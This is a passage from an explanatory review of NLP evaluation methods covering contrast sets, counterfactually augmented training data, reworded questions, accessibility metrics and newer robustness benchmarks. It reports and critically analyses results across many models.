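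For most of the ten datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. Three people spent about 70 hours editing 588 IMDb film reviews, or about seven minutes per review. Sentences for a grammar task took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed the required change and the editor then had to redo part of the grammatical analysis.

### Results on ten datasets

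For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues trained a model that was at or near the state of the art at the time on the original training set, then tested it on both the original test set and the edited items. The table shows accuracy, except that it shows F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO, and the share of correct attachments for the grammar task. The number of edits per set is an average.

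| Dataset | Task | Edits per set | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase modify? | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
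| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a cause and effect to a new situation | 1 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on a paragraph | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long or how often things happen | 1 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Every model did worse on the edited items, by between 4.6 points (PERSPECTRUM) and 25.7 points (DROP). The grammar test used a parser, a program that works out which words depend on which. The phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs, while choosing at random between the two options would give 25%. Gardner and colleagues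 infer that it chose an attachment based on the words before the phrase and almost never changed it in response to the words inside. A parser of the same design scored 95.7% on a standard test of English grammar, where such cases are too rare to affect the score much.

Edited items might be harder or less clear than the originals. To check this, team members who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original items and one edited version of each on four of the datasets.

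| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Change for people | Change for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | −0.4 | −9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | −6.8 | −15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | −3.0 | −15.2 |

On IMDb and ROPES, added difficulty explains little of the model's drop in score. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points, nearly half as much as the model. Part of that loss may be chance, since so few items were tested, but some of the edited Quoref questions were probably harder or less clear. The people tested were NLP researchers who knew what kind of edit to expect, so ordinary readers might lose more.

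The check did not cover DROP or MC-TACO, which had the largest falls. This matters for DROP because some of the edits deliberately added reasoning steps. In a sample of 100 edited questions, however, the model did best on those with added steps, with an F1 of 67.5, compared with 53.2 where the editors had reversed a meaning (such as "shortest" to "longest") and 47.3 where they had changed the order of events. Changing the order of events stops a known shortcut from working, because the original questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph.

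### What happens in a failed pair

The IMDb scores also give some idea of how the model fails. It was wrong on 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones, and it made at least one error in 22.2% of the pairs. The share of pairs in which it got both reviews wrong should therefore be

6.2 + 15.8 − 22.2 = −0.2%.

A negative share is impossible, and rounding is too small to explain it, so the 93.8% on original reviews cannot come from exactly the same reviews and the same run of the model as the other two figures. The reviews come from an earlier paper, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). Its BERT model, with the same setup and training data, scored 93.2% on the 488 originals. With that figure, the model would get both reviews wrong in 0.4% of pairs, or about two out of 488.

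In nearly all of the roughly 108 failed pairs, the model got exactly one review right. The two reviews have opposite labels, so the model must have given both the same label. Usually it labeled the original correctly and gave the edited version the same label.

A model's probabilities may shift in response to an edit even when its answer stays the same. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) examined these probabilities using program-generated pairs of cases. In one pair, the price of a product plus shipping has to be less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. The total is 500.83 in the first case and 500.85 in the second. Perplexity Decider, a model built to choose between fixed options, gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 in the first case and 0.84 in the second. The change was in the right direction but far too small to alter the answer. Across 2,400 yes/no pairs, the model gave "yes" a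 higher probability in the case where it was correct 92.3% of the time, but it answered both cases correctly in only 74.1% of pairs.

### Comparing consistency scores

Consistency falls as sets get larger, even if a model is equally accurate on every item. Suppose a model is right on 80% of items and its errors are independent. It will get every item right in 64% of sets with two items, 51% of sets with three and 26% of sets with six. An IMDb set has two items, an NLVR2 set has about three and a BoolQ set has nearly six. Random guessing between two answers would give a consistency of 25% on IMDb, about 12.5% on NLVR2 and under 2% on BoolQ.

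The consistency scores of 30.1% on NLVR2 and 77.8% on IMDb are therefore not directly comparable, and BoolQ's 59.0% is more impressive than it looks. If all the BoolQ sets had the average size and the errors were independent, the model's accuracy would give a consistency of only about 17%, so its errors must be concentrated in certain sets. The 59.0% also has a sampling error of about 12 points either way, because there are only 70 BoolQ sets. Consistency is more useful for comparing two models on the same sets than for comparing scores across datasets.

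A low score can also mean that a model was bad at the original task. *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities* (2024) uses a more lenient measure that counts only pairs in which the model got the original right. By this measure, the IMDb model scores about 83% (77.8 / 93.8) and the parser about 27% (17.3 / 64.7). The parser's errors on the original sentences therefore don't fully explain its trouble with the edits.

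All these figures are limited because contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", as Gardner and colleagues put it. They can reveal a wrong boundary but cannot confirm a right one. A model could pass the White House pair by answering "no" whenever a question names a person. It would fail another edit, such as "Did John Adams live in the White House?", but nobody can write every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat consistency as an upper bound on how well a model's boundary matches the correct one near the test items.

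### Training on edited items

If a model fails on edited items because its training data had none like them, adding such items to the training data should help. Kaushik and colleagues tested this before the first contrast sets appeared. They asked crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. For SNLI, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis to produce each of the two other labels. Kaushik and colleagues call the resulting data counterfactually augmented, because each edited text shows what the original would have looked like with a different label. Each edit took four to five minutes, and the study cost $10,778.

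Simple models relied heavily on words that the editors left unchanged. A support vector machine, a classifier that gives each word a weight, was trained on 1,707 original reviews. It scored 80.0% on original reviews but 51.0% on edited ones, no better than guessing. It had learned to associate "romantic" with good reviews and "horror" with bad ones. Training on originals and edits together broke these associations, because "horror" now appeared in both a positive and a negative version of the same review. The model trained on both scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edits.

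BERT lost much less accuracy on film reviews. After training on 19,000 originals, it scored 93.2% on original reviews and 88.3% on crowd-edited ones. The BERT model that Gardner and colleagues tested scored 84.2% on the experts' edits of the same reviews, so expert edits seem somewhat harder. BERT's accuracy fell much more on SNLI.

| BERT's training data | SNLI, original (%) | Edited premise (%) | Edited hypothesis (%) |
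|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 pairs, mostly edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Even with 500,000 training pairs, BERT was right on only 54.3% of pairs with a new premise. The accuracy of a model given only the hypotheses fell from 69.0% on the original items to 15.4% on the pairs with new premises, less than half the accuracy of guessing. RoBERTa did much better on the premises that Srikanth and Rudinger edited, so the size of the effect depends on the model and the edits.

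Training on a few thousand edited pairs raised the score on new premises by 20 points compared with training on the same amount of ordinary data. But the edited test items came from the same distribution as the training edits, so the model may partly have learned the editors' habits. Tests on data from other sources are more informative, and for sentiment the results were encouraging. BERT trained on both original and edited reviews did better than BERT trained on an equal number of original reviews when tested on Amazon product reviews (85.1% against 80.0%), tweets (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%).

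The gain disappeared for natural language inference. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on Kaushik's 8,300 SNLI pairs and found that it did no better on MultiNLI than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals they came from did help, but so would adding any new data. The edited set was also less varied, with about 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. When hypotheses ended in "and false is not true", the model trained with edits did worse than the one trained on the originals alone. Huang and colleagues conclude that if an edit takes a worker as long as a new item, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. They still recommend edited items for testing.

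*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why the results are so mixed. An edit makes the words it leaves unchanged look irrelevant, including words that matter. Suppose the premise is about two children eating a pizza, and an editor turns "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model can learn from this pair that the verb matters. But every other word appears with both labels, so the model also learns that the number of children does not matter. It may then miss the contradiction in "The three children near the lady are eating something".

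Joshi and He prove a version of this for a simple linear model. They divide the features of a text into genuine cues, whose link to the label always holds, and spurious ones, whose link can change. If editors change all the genuine cues, the model learns to ignore the spurious ones completely. If they change only some, the result can be worse than with no edits. In the case Joshi and He work out, this happens when the edited cues carry less than about 77% of the genuine cues' total strength, measured as a squared length.

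Experimental results with RoBERTa matched the theory. After training on SNLI edits that only inserted words, RoBERTa scored 79.3% on new edits of that kind, compared with 74.9% after training on ordinary data. But on edits that changed a negation, it scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% after training on ordinary data. Joshi and He also found that workers often used a negation to create a contradiction, which strengthened the existing link between negation and contradiction. This supports Huang and colleagues' suspicion about the items ending in "and false is not true".

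The benefit also shrank with better models. With training sets of equal size, BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI after training on edited SNLI data and 59.7% after training on ordinary data, a difference within the noise. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. Joshi and He suggest that a well-pretrained model can already learn from ordinary data most of what the edits were meant to teach. More varied edits may still help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, and they report gains in sentiment classification on both the original kind of text and other kinds.

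### Machine-written edits and newer models

In 2020 Gardner and colleagues saw little hope of generating contrast sets automatically, because a program that can reliably change the correct answer must already be able to do the task. Language models have since improved enough to make it worth trying. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (Lin, 2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit SNLI hypotheses, producing 3,000 new items in 90 minutes. A fine-tuned ELECTRA-small model scored 89.0% on the original test set and 83.2% on the edited items.

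Lin then added the 3,000 items to the training data and reports that accuracy on them rose to 90.6%. That gain is weak evidence of improvement, because the model was tested on items it had trained on. The rise from 85.0% to 87.9% on a second generated set is better evidence. The edited items may also be easier than ones an expert would write, because the prompt told Gemini to make contradictions obvious. Lin checked only a tenth of the items by hand.

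Other language models could do some of the checking. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested this on reviews that crowd workers had edited to change the opinion of the food or the service. Two language models rejected 84% of the edits that most human labelers said had not changed the label. Of the pairs the models accepted, 94% were correct according to the human labels. The remaining 6% error rate is tolerable when a model's score falls by 25 points but too high when it falls by only five.

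Contrast-set results for the prompted models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, especially on tests of sentence meaning. Several related tests suggest that the old reliance on annotators' habits has given way to a similar weakness, in which a model recalls a familiar question and answers that instead of the one it was given. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made subtle changes to the conditions of school-level problems. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, two of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, often lost more than 60% of their performance. Some of the changed problems have no solution, and a model might reasonably take a strange condition for a typing error. To test this, the researchers told the models that the question was correct and should be answered exactly as written. This helped somewhat, but most of the loss remained, and scores on the original problems generally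 fell.

The text part of that test has only 158 questions, all in Chinese, according to *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025). Newer models may do better. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions that sound like riddles but contain no trick. On average, the models still answered as if there were a trick in 49.7% of trials, compared with 82.7% for real riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the questions literally, but each of the other eight models answered as if there were a trick more than a third of the time.

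A similar problem occurs when a model is given a text to read. *LastingBench* (2025) changed questions so that they contradicted the originals, and let models answer "I don't know". Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, still gave the original answer to 40% of the changed questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the people, places and numbers in documents with invented ones. Where this changed the correct answer, every model tested got worse at questions that required reasoning. The drops were modest, with five models falling significantly, by 4.4% to 15.6%, on questions about time. Some of the decline may come from the unfamiliar names, since a few models also did worse where the answer had stayed the same.

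Zhuang and colleagues report the highest recent scores, counting a group of related cases as correct only if the model gets every case right. GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model from 2026, scored 81.5% at its lowest reasoning setting and 93.5% at a higher one, though the second run also allowed longer outputs and used different sampling. Guessing would score about 16% on the full benchmark. The tasks involve prices, bookings and permissions, so they test whether a model applies rules to details more than whether it understands varied language. The researchers also work for a company whose own models lead their main ranking. But their programs can generate new cases for about half of the tasks, which makes it less likely that a model has already seen the answers. Gardner and colleagues published their contrast sets in 2020, so a prompted model that does well on them today may have seen both the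 originals and the edits in training.

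## Rewordings that leave the correct answer unchanged

A contrast set checks whether a model changes its answer when the correct answer changes, while rewording a question checks whether the model still answers correctly when the meaning stays the same. If "What is the capital of France?" becomes "Which city is France's capital?", the correct answer is still Paris, and a model that understood the first question should get the second right too. If it gets only one right, something other than the meaning has affected its answer.

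A rewording can expose a shortcut only if it removes the cue that the shortcut relies on. A model that always names the best-known city of the country in the question would answer both questions about France correctly. Replacing France with Australia would expose the shortcut, because the model would answer Sydney when the capital is Canberra. Passing a set of rewordings is therefore limited evidence of understanding, and failing one is more informative, provided the new wording asks the same thing.

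### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

Researchers who need thousands of rewordings usually have a language model write them. That model may add or drop a condition, and a tested model marked wrong may then have answered the new question correctly. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues complain in *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026) that earlier work often skipped rigorous checks for this. Their own procedure has four steps.

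1. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrites each question. The prompt includes a hint about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or about tone, such as formal or casual.
2. A program discards any version that shares more than 80% of its words with the original, since near copies test very little.
3. A language model judges whether the two versions ask for exactly the same thing.
4. An NLI model checks that each version entails the other.

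In July, GPT-4.1-mini also judged the rewordings in the third step, so it was checking its own output. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study in October, for which the group replaced that judge with two stronger models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The fourth step still uses BART, a model of BERT's generation, fine-tuned on MultiNLI. BERT models with the same fine-tuning usually labelled "The doctor was paid by the actor" as entailing "The doctor paid the actor". If BART has the same weakness, only the judges in the third step can reject a rewording that swaps who did what.

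Five people then compared 1,072 pairs of questions from three of the six benchmarks in the October study. They agreed with the automatic checks on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs. Even small error rates matter when a model has to get every version right. If 2.3% of rewordings were faulty and the faults were spread at random, a question with six rewordings would have a 13% chance of including at least one faulty version (1 − 0.977⁶).

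A rewording can be faulty even when it keeps the meaning. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026), two annotators checked 20 English rewordings of answer options, and both rejected the same one. The question was "Which two terms are used to describe weather?", and the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" had become "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The new version means the same but no longer consists of two terms.

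### Formats, instructions and questions

Prompted models can be sensitive even to the layout of a prompt. Faghih and colleagues report that Sclar and colleagues found trivial formatting changes could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points, though this was the most extreme case. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions given to models. According to Faghih and colleagues, such changes can alter both scores and rankings, and Mizrahi's group proposed testing models on several versions of the instructions. A model that fails after a change of this kind may have understood the question but misread what form the answer should take.

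Rewording the question itself is a more direct test of understanding. Gan and Ng found substantial drops in accuracy on reworded SQuAD questions. Lunardi and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded questions from newer benchmarks. Faghih and colleagues note that scores again fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. A leaderboard can therefore rank models sensibly but overstate how well they would all do on other wordings.

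In their July study, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), and MATH-500 (harder mathematical problems). They compared accuracy on the original wording with average accuracy over all wordings and with the accuracy of a majority vote, which uses the most frequent result for each question. The table shows three of the models.

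| Benchmark | Model | Original wording (%) | Average over wordings (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 93.6 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-3 8B | 93.2 | 87.0 | 91.6 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-3 8B | 47.4 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4.1 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| MATH-500 | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 49.2 | 52.4 | 53.0 |

A drop in accuracy after rewording does not prove that a model had memorised the original questions. Rewording raised the average for five of the 13 models on TruthfulQA and for two on MATH-500, which memorisation would not explain. Memorisation is a more plausible explanation on GSM8K, where all 13 models did worse, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Even there, the majority vote recovered most of the loss for most models. These models typically got most wordings of a problem right and failed on a few, whereas a model that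 knew only the answer to the original wording would fail on most of the others. Researchers can test for memorisation more directly by using new questions or changing the numbers in the old ones.

Faulty rewordings may also have caused part of the drop on GSM8K. In July, the average accuracy of the six Qwen-3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) over all wordings was 5.4 points below the original accuracy. In October, with the stronger judges, the difference was 2.1 points. The two studies did not use exactly the same questions, so the judges may not account for the whole change.

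Accuracy can change little even when the results on many individual questions change. GPT-3.5's majority-vote accuracy on TruthfulQA was half a point higher than its accuracy on the original wording, because gains and losses on individual questions nearly cancelled out. The majority result differed from the original result on 16.5% of the questions. Across all models and benchmarks, this share was as high as 23%. For factual questions, the researchers also counted a switch between a wrong answer and no answer as a change. GPT-3.5's share on SimpleQA was 21.8%, which must include many such switches because the model answered only 9.1% of the questions correctly in their original wording.

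### Accessibility

In October, Faghih and colleagues proposed measuring each question by how often a model gets it right across wordings. They call this the question's accessibility,

A_q = Pr(the model answers a random wording of question q correctly),

and estimate it by the share of tested wordings that the model gets right. The original wording counts as one of them. Averaging A_q over all questions gives the model's mean accessibility, which is its chance of success on a random question in a random wording.

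Two further measures describe what happens when a model sees k random wordings of the same question:

Access@k = average over questions of [1 − (1 − A_q)^k]

Reliable@k = average over questions of [A_q^k]

Access@k is the chance that the model gets at least one of the k wordings right, and Reliable@k is the chance that it gets them all right. With k = 1, both equal mean accessibility.

Suppose two models both have a mean accessibility of 0.6. One solves 60% of the questions in every wording and the rest in none. The other solves every question, but only in 60% of its wordings.

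| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accessibility | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Access@5 | 0.60 | 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99 |
| Reliable@5 | 0.60 | 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 |

Both models would score about 60% on an ordinary benchmark, which uses one wording per question. The second model would be more useful to someone who can check the answers and try again, such as a programmer with a test suite, but the first would be better if nobody checks the answers. Reliable@k also comes closer to measuring what people usually mean by understanding a question.

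Faghih and colleagues tested between 18 and 21 models on each of six benchmarks, with a median of seven to ten wordings per question. They added MMLU and BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, to the four benchmarks from July. No model in this part of the study used a built-in thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The table gives each column's median over the models, so subtracting one column from another does not give exactly the difference shown.

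| Benchmark | Original accuracy (%) | Right in every wording (%) | Right in at least one (%) | Depends on wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 19.7 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 | 23.6 |
| MMLU | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 | 37.0 |
| BFCL | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 | 23.5 |

The typical model answered more than half of TruthfulQA's questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. SimpleQA's figure is low only because most models could not answer its questions in any wording. Like contrast consistency, these shares depend on the number of versions. Adding wordings can move a question into the last column but not out of it, so TruthfulQA's figure is somewhat higher with its median of nine wordings than it would be with seven.

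Faghih and colleagues count a question as within a model's latent capability if the model gets it right in at least one wording. This is a generous standard for multiple-choice tests. A model that made a new random guess among four options for each of seven wordings would be right at least once on 87% of questions (1 − 0.75⁷), which is also the models' median on MMLU. The models clearly did not guess at everything, since their median accuracy was 70.6%, but some of their isolated successes were probably luck. Guessing hardly affects the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording.

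Faulty rewordings could make a reliable model look unreliable. On GSM8K, the median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved in the original wording. For the least affected model, the figure was 8%. That model would also have failed any rewording so faulty that no model could give the expected answer, so such rewordings affect at most about 8% of the problems it had solved.

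A single wording can also misrepresent how a model usually does on a question. On 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of MMLU questions, the typical model got the original wording right but most wordings wrong, or vice versa. Some of these reversals would mislead an analyst who studied a model's errors one by one, even though accuracy and mean accessibility ranked the models in almost the same order.

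### Models with the same average

Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibility on a benchmark differed by no more than two points. In 53% of these pairs, one model had the higher Access@5 and the other the higher Reliable@5. That is less surprising than it sounds. For k = 2 the two measures always add up to twice the mean accessibility, because

1 − (1 − a)² + a² = 2a.

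If two models have the same mean, whichever leads on Access@2 must therefore trail by exactly as much on Reliable@2.

A similar result holds for larger k. Faghih and colleagues plot, for each possible level of accessibility, the share of questions that reach at least that level. In the two-model example, the first model's line is flat at 0.60, while the second's stays at 1 until the required level passes 0.6 and then drops to 0. They prove that if two models have equal means and their lines cross exactly once, the one with more questions at the high levels does at least as well on Reliable@k, and no better on Access@k, for every k. This is because Reliable@k averages a^k, which is convex, so the average is higher when accessibility is close to 0 on some questions and close to 1 on others. Access@k averages 1 − (1 − a)^k, which is concave, so it is higher when accessibility varies less across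 questions.

The size of the differences is therefore more informative than how often the order changes. Both differences exceeded two points in only 11 of the 118 pairs. The largest differences were between LLaMA-3 8B and its successor LLaMA-3.1 8B on MMLU. Their means were within 0.1 points of each other, but the older model scored 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points more reliable than Qwen-3 1.7B, a much smaller model with almost the same mean.

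Larger models were usually more reliable. Faghih and colleagues compared each model on GSM8K with the next size up in its family. From the smaller model to the larger, average accuracy rose from 88.0% to 94.6%, and the share of problems solved in every wording rose from 67.7% to 81.0%. Turning on thinking mode had mixed effects on the six Qwen-3 models. It raised the share of questions answered correctly in every wording from 13.7% to 23.9% on TruthfulQA and from 70.5% to 78.3% on GSM8K. But it lowered that share from 51.6% to 40.6% on MMLU, although accuracy there fell by only three points. Qwen-3 8B became less reliable on MMLU even though its accuracy rose by 6.2 points.

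These results come mostly from small and older models. GPT-5.4-Mini was the newest, and the study included none of the leading models of 2026. All the questions were in English. A single language model wrote the rewordings, so they may differ from how people would phrase the same requests.

Developers can test for accessibility with no more prompts than an ordinary benchmark run by using two wordings for each of half the questions instead of one wording for all of them. In simulations with the existing results, this method estimated mean accessibility about as precisely as accuracy on every benchmark except MATH-500, which had only 106 questions.

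### Wording or chance

A model may give different answers to the same wording, since developers often let it choose each next word partly at random. Some of the apparent effect of rewording could be this noise. To separate the two, Faghih and colleagues gave four models about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, each in seven wordings, and collected five answers to every wording. They compared how often two answers to the same question differed in correctness when the wording was the same and when it was different.

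In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers disagreed more often when the question was worded differently than when the wording was the same. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, answers disagreed 17.2% of the time across different wordings and 6.6% of the time for the same wording. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, leaving little room for disagreement.

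They also compared five attempts at one wording with one attempt at each of five wordings. Varying the wording raised the chance that at least one attempt succeeded by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance that all five did by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Testers who only repeat the same prompt will therefore overestimate how reliable a model is for people who phrase things differently.

For the main results, Faghih and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next word. This should remove the randomness, but some remained because the software that runs the models is not perfectly repeatable. When they ran four models on GSM8K a second time, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the individual results changed, and so did the estimated accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of the problems. This noise must therefore account for some of the 20% of GSM8K problems whose outcome seemed to depend on the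 wording, but it is much too small to explain the 55% on TruthfulQA.

### Rewording only the answers

Testers often score multiple-choice questions without asking the model to write anything. They calculate how probable the model finds the exact words of each option after the question, and count the most probable option as its answer:

chosen answer = the option aᵢ with the highest log P(aᵢ | q).

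This method takes little compute and works even for models that haven't been trained to follow instructions. But a model may assign an option a low probability because its wording is rare, even if the answer is correct. Janeiro and colleagues tested how much this matters by rewording the options and leaving the questions unchanged.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote up to five rewordings of each answer option. In one experiment, the researchers replaced only the right answer with the version that had the highest probability under the tested model. In another, they replaced only the wrong options this way. Their proposed method, ParaEval, uses the most probable version of every option. The table shows results for English models they trained themselves, with one, three and eight billion parameters (1B, 3B and 8B).

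| Test and model size | Original options (%) | Best wording of right answer only (%) | Best wording of every option (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, 1B | 72.3 | 79.9 | 70.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, 3B | 46.9 | 61.3 | 48.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 54.4 | 68.2 | 56.7 |
| HellaSwag, 8B | 54.6 | 60.5 | 51.6 |
| MMLU, 1B | 33.3 | 62.5 | 34.0 |
| MMLU, 8B | 41.2 | 69.6 | 42.1 |

Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy on ARC by 12 or 13 points. Janeiro and colleagues conclude that many errors under ordinary scoring come from mismatches in phrasing rather than a lack of knowledge.

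The results do not fully support this conclusion, because choosing the most probable of several versions in itself raises an option's score. If a model rated every phrase at random, and the right answer had six versions while each of the three wrong options had one, the right answer would get the highest rating 6/9 of the time, or 67%. If each wrong option had six versions and the right answer had only one, the right answer would win one time in 19, or 5%. The effect is smaller in real models, because they tend to give similar ratings to different versions of the same answer. Still, the 1B model's jump on MMLU from 33.3% to 62.5% is not evidence that it knew the answers.

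Janeiro and colleagues acknowledge that rewording only the right answer inflates scores, which is why ParaEval rewords every option. Rewording every option changed accuracy by at most about three points in any row of the table. The changes were similar in size for four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. Their English scores on ARC-Challenge rose by less than one point, but the three tested on HellaSwag in English scored about three points lower on it.

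Many individual answers changed nonetheless. On ARC-Easy, ParaEval turned 102 of the 1B model's wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones, together about a tenth of the test. On one question, the model chose the correct option only after it was reworded from "parasite-host" to "parasitism". On another, its correct answer apparently depended on the original phrasing. It chose "They slow down" over "They speed up", but when these became "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", it gave the two almost equal probability and chose the wrong one.

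Some of the new versions change more than the wording. In a question about identifying a mineral, the correct option "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" became "Streak test", the name of the procedure. A model that has learned to associate that name with minerals could choose it without having learned what the test involves.

Janeiro and colleagues have better evidence from two 1B models trained on the same English documents, one on the original text and the other on a version that a language model had translated into Spanish and back. The model trained on the original text scored 2.3 points higher on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag. Under ParaEval, the ARC-Easy gap nearly disappeared, and the other model led by just over one point on HellaSwag. If the original gaps came from content lost in translation, rewording the options should not have closed them. A difference of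 a few points between models scored in this way may therefore reflect only how closely each model's training text matches the benchmark's phrasing.

Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording therefore comes from how models are scored. On ARC-Easy, Janeiro and colleagues' English model led their Spanish one by 5.3 points when scored by comparing probabilities, but the two were level when scored on their written answers. Probability scoring does not explain the accessibility results, because Faghih and colleagues scored the models' written answers.

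### Humanity's First Exam

The strongest models of 2026 make few mistakes on simple questions, so measuring their reliability takes repeated testing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a benchmark for this purpose. Its 544 short text and image prompts come in families of four, and each family starts from a "seed" prompt that most people can solve without special knowledge. For one seed, the model has to work out how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

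The researchers, mostly from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models. The best five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. But when a model had to get all four prompts in a family right on repeated attempts, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time. Weaker models were far less reliable, and one passed only 18.6% of the families under the strict rule.

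As with contrast consistency, requiring several right answers lowers the score by itself. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get all four prompts right on both attempts only 78% of the time (0.97⁸). The best five models did better than that, so their errors must have been concentrated in certain families. This suggests specific weaknesses more than a small chance of failure on every prompt.

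These results are not directly comparable with results on reworded questions, because the prompts in a family are closely related tasks, not paraphrases of one question. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes them as "slight variations". A model may fail one prompt because its task is slightly harder, even if wording does not affect the model.

How the researchers chose the seeds also makes failures more common than in ordinary use. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd in a leading model. Models released after the selection in May and June 2026 have an advantage, because the researchers did not choose seeds that those models had failed.

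The benchmark is also less informative about language than about vision. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols. The remaining 27% were spread over tasks as different as arithmetic, everyday physics and following instructions.

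## Repeating the tests with new questions and newer models

Researchers can check a high score by writing new questions with the original method and giving them to the same models. This is a stricter check than rewording the old questions, which leaves most of each question unchanged. If years of competition have tuned the models to the old test set, they should do worse on the new one. Researchers also give newer models the tests that earlier models failed, to see whether the newer ones fail them too.

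### A second test set for SQuAD

By 2020, developers had competed on SQuAD for almost four years. When developers keep a design because it raised the test score, they fit their next model slightly to the test set, even if they can't see the answers. Scores can then rise faster than the models' ability to answer new questions, which machine learning researchers call adaptive overfitting. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) looked for it in more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard. Because developers had uploaded their models, the researchers could run each one exactly as submitted.

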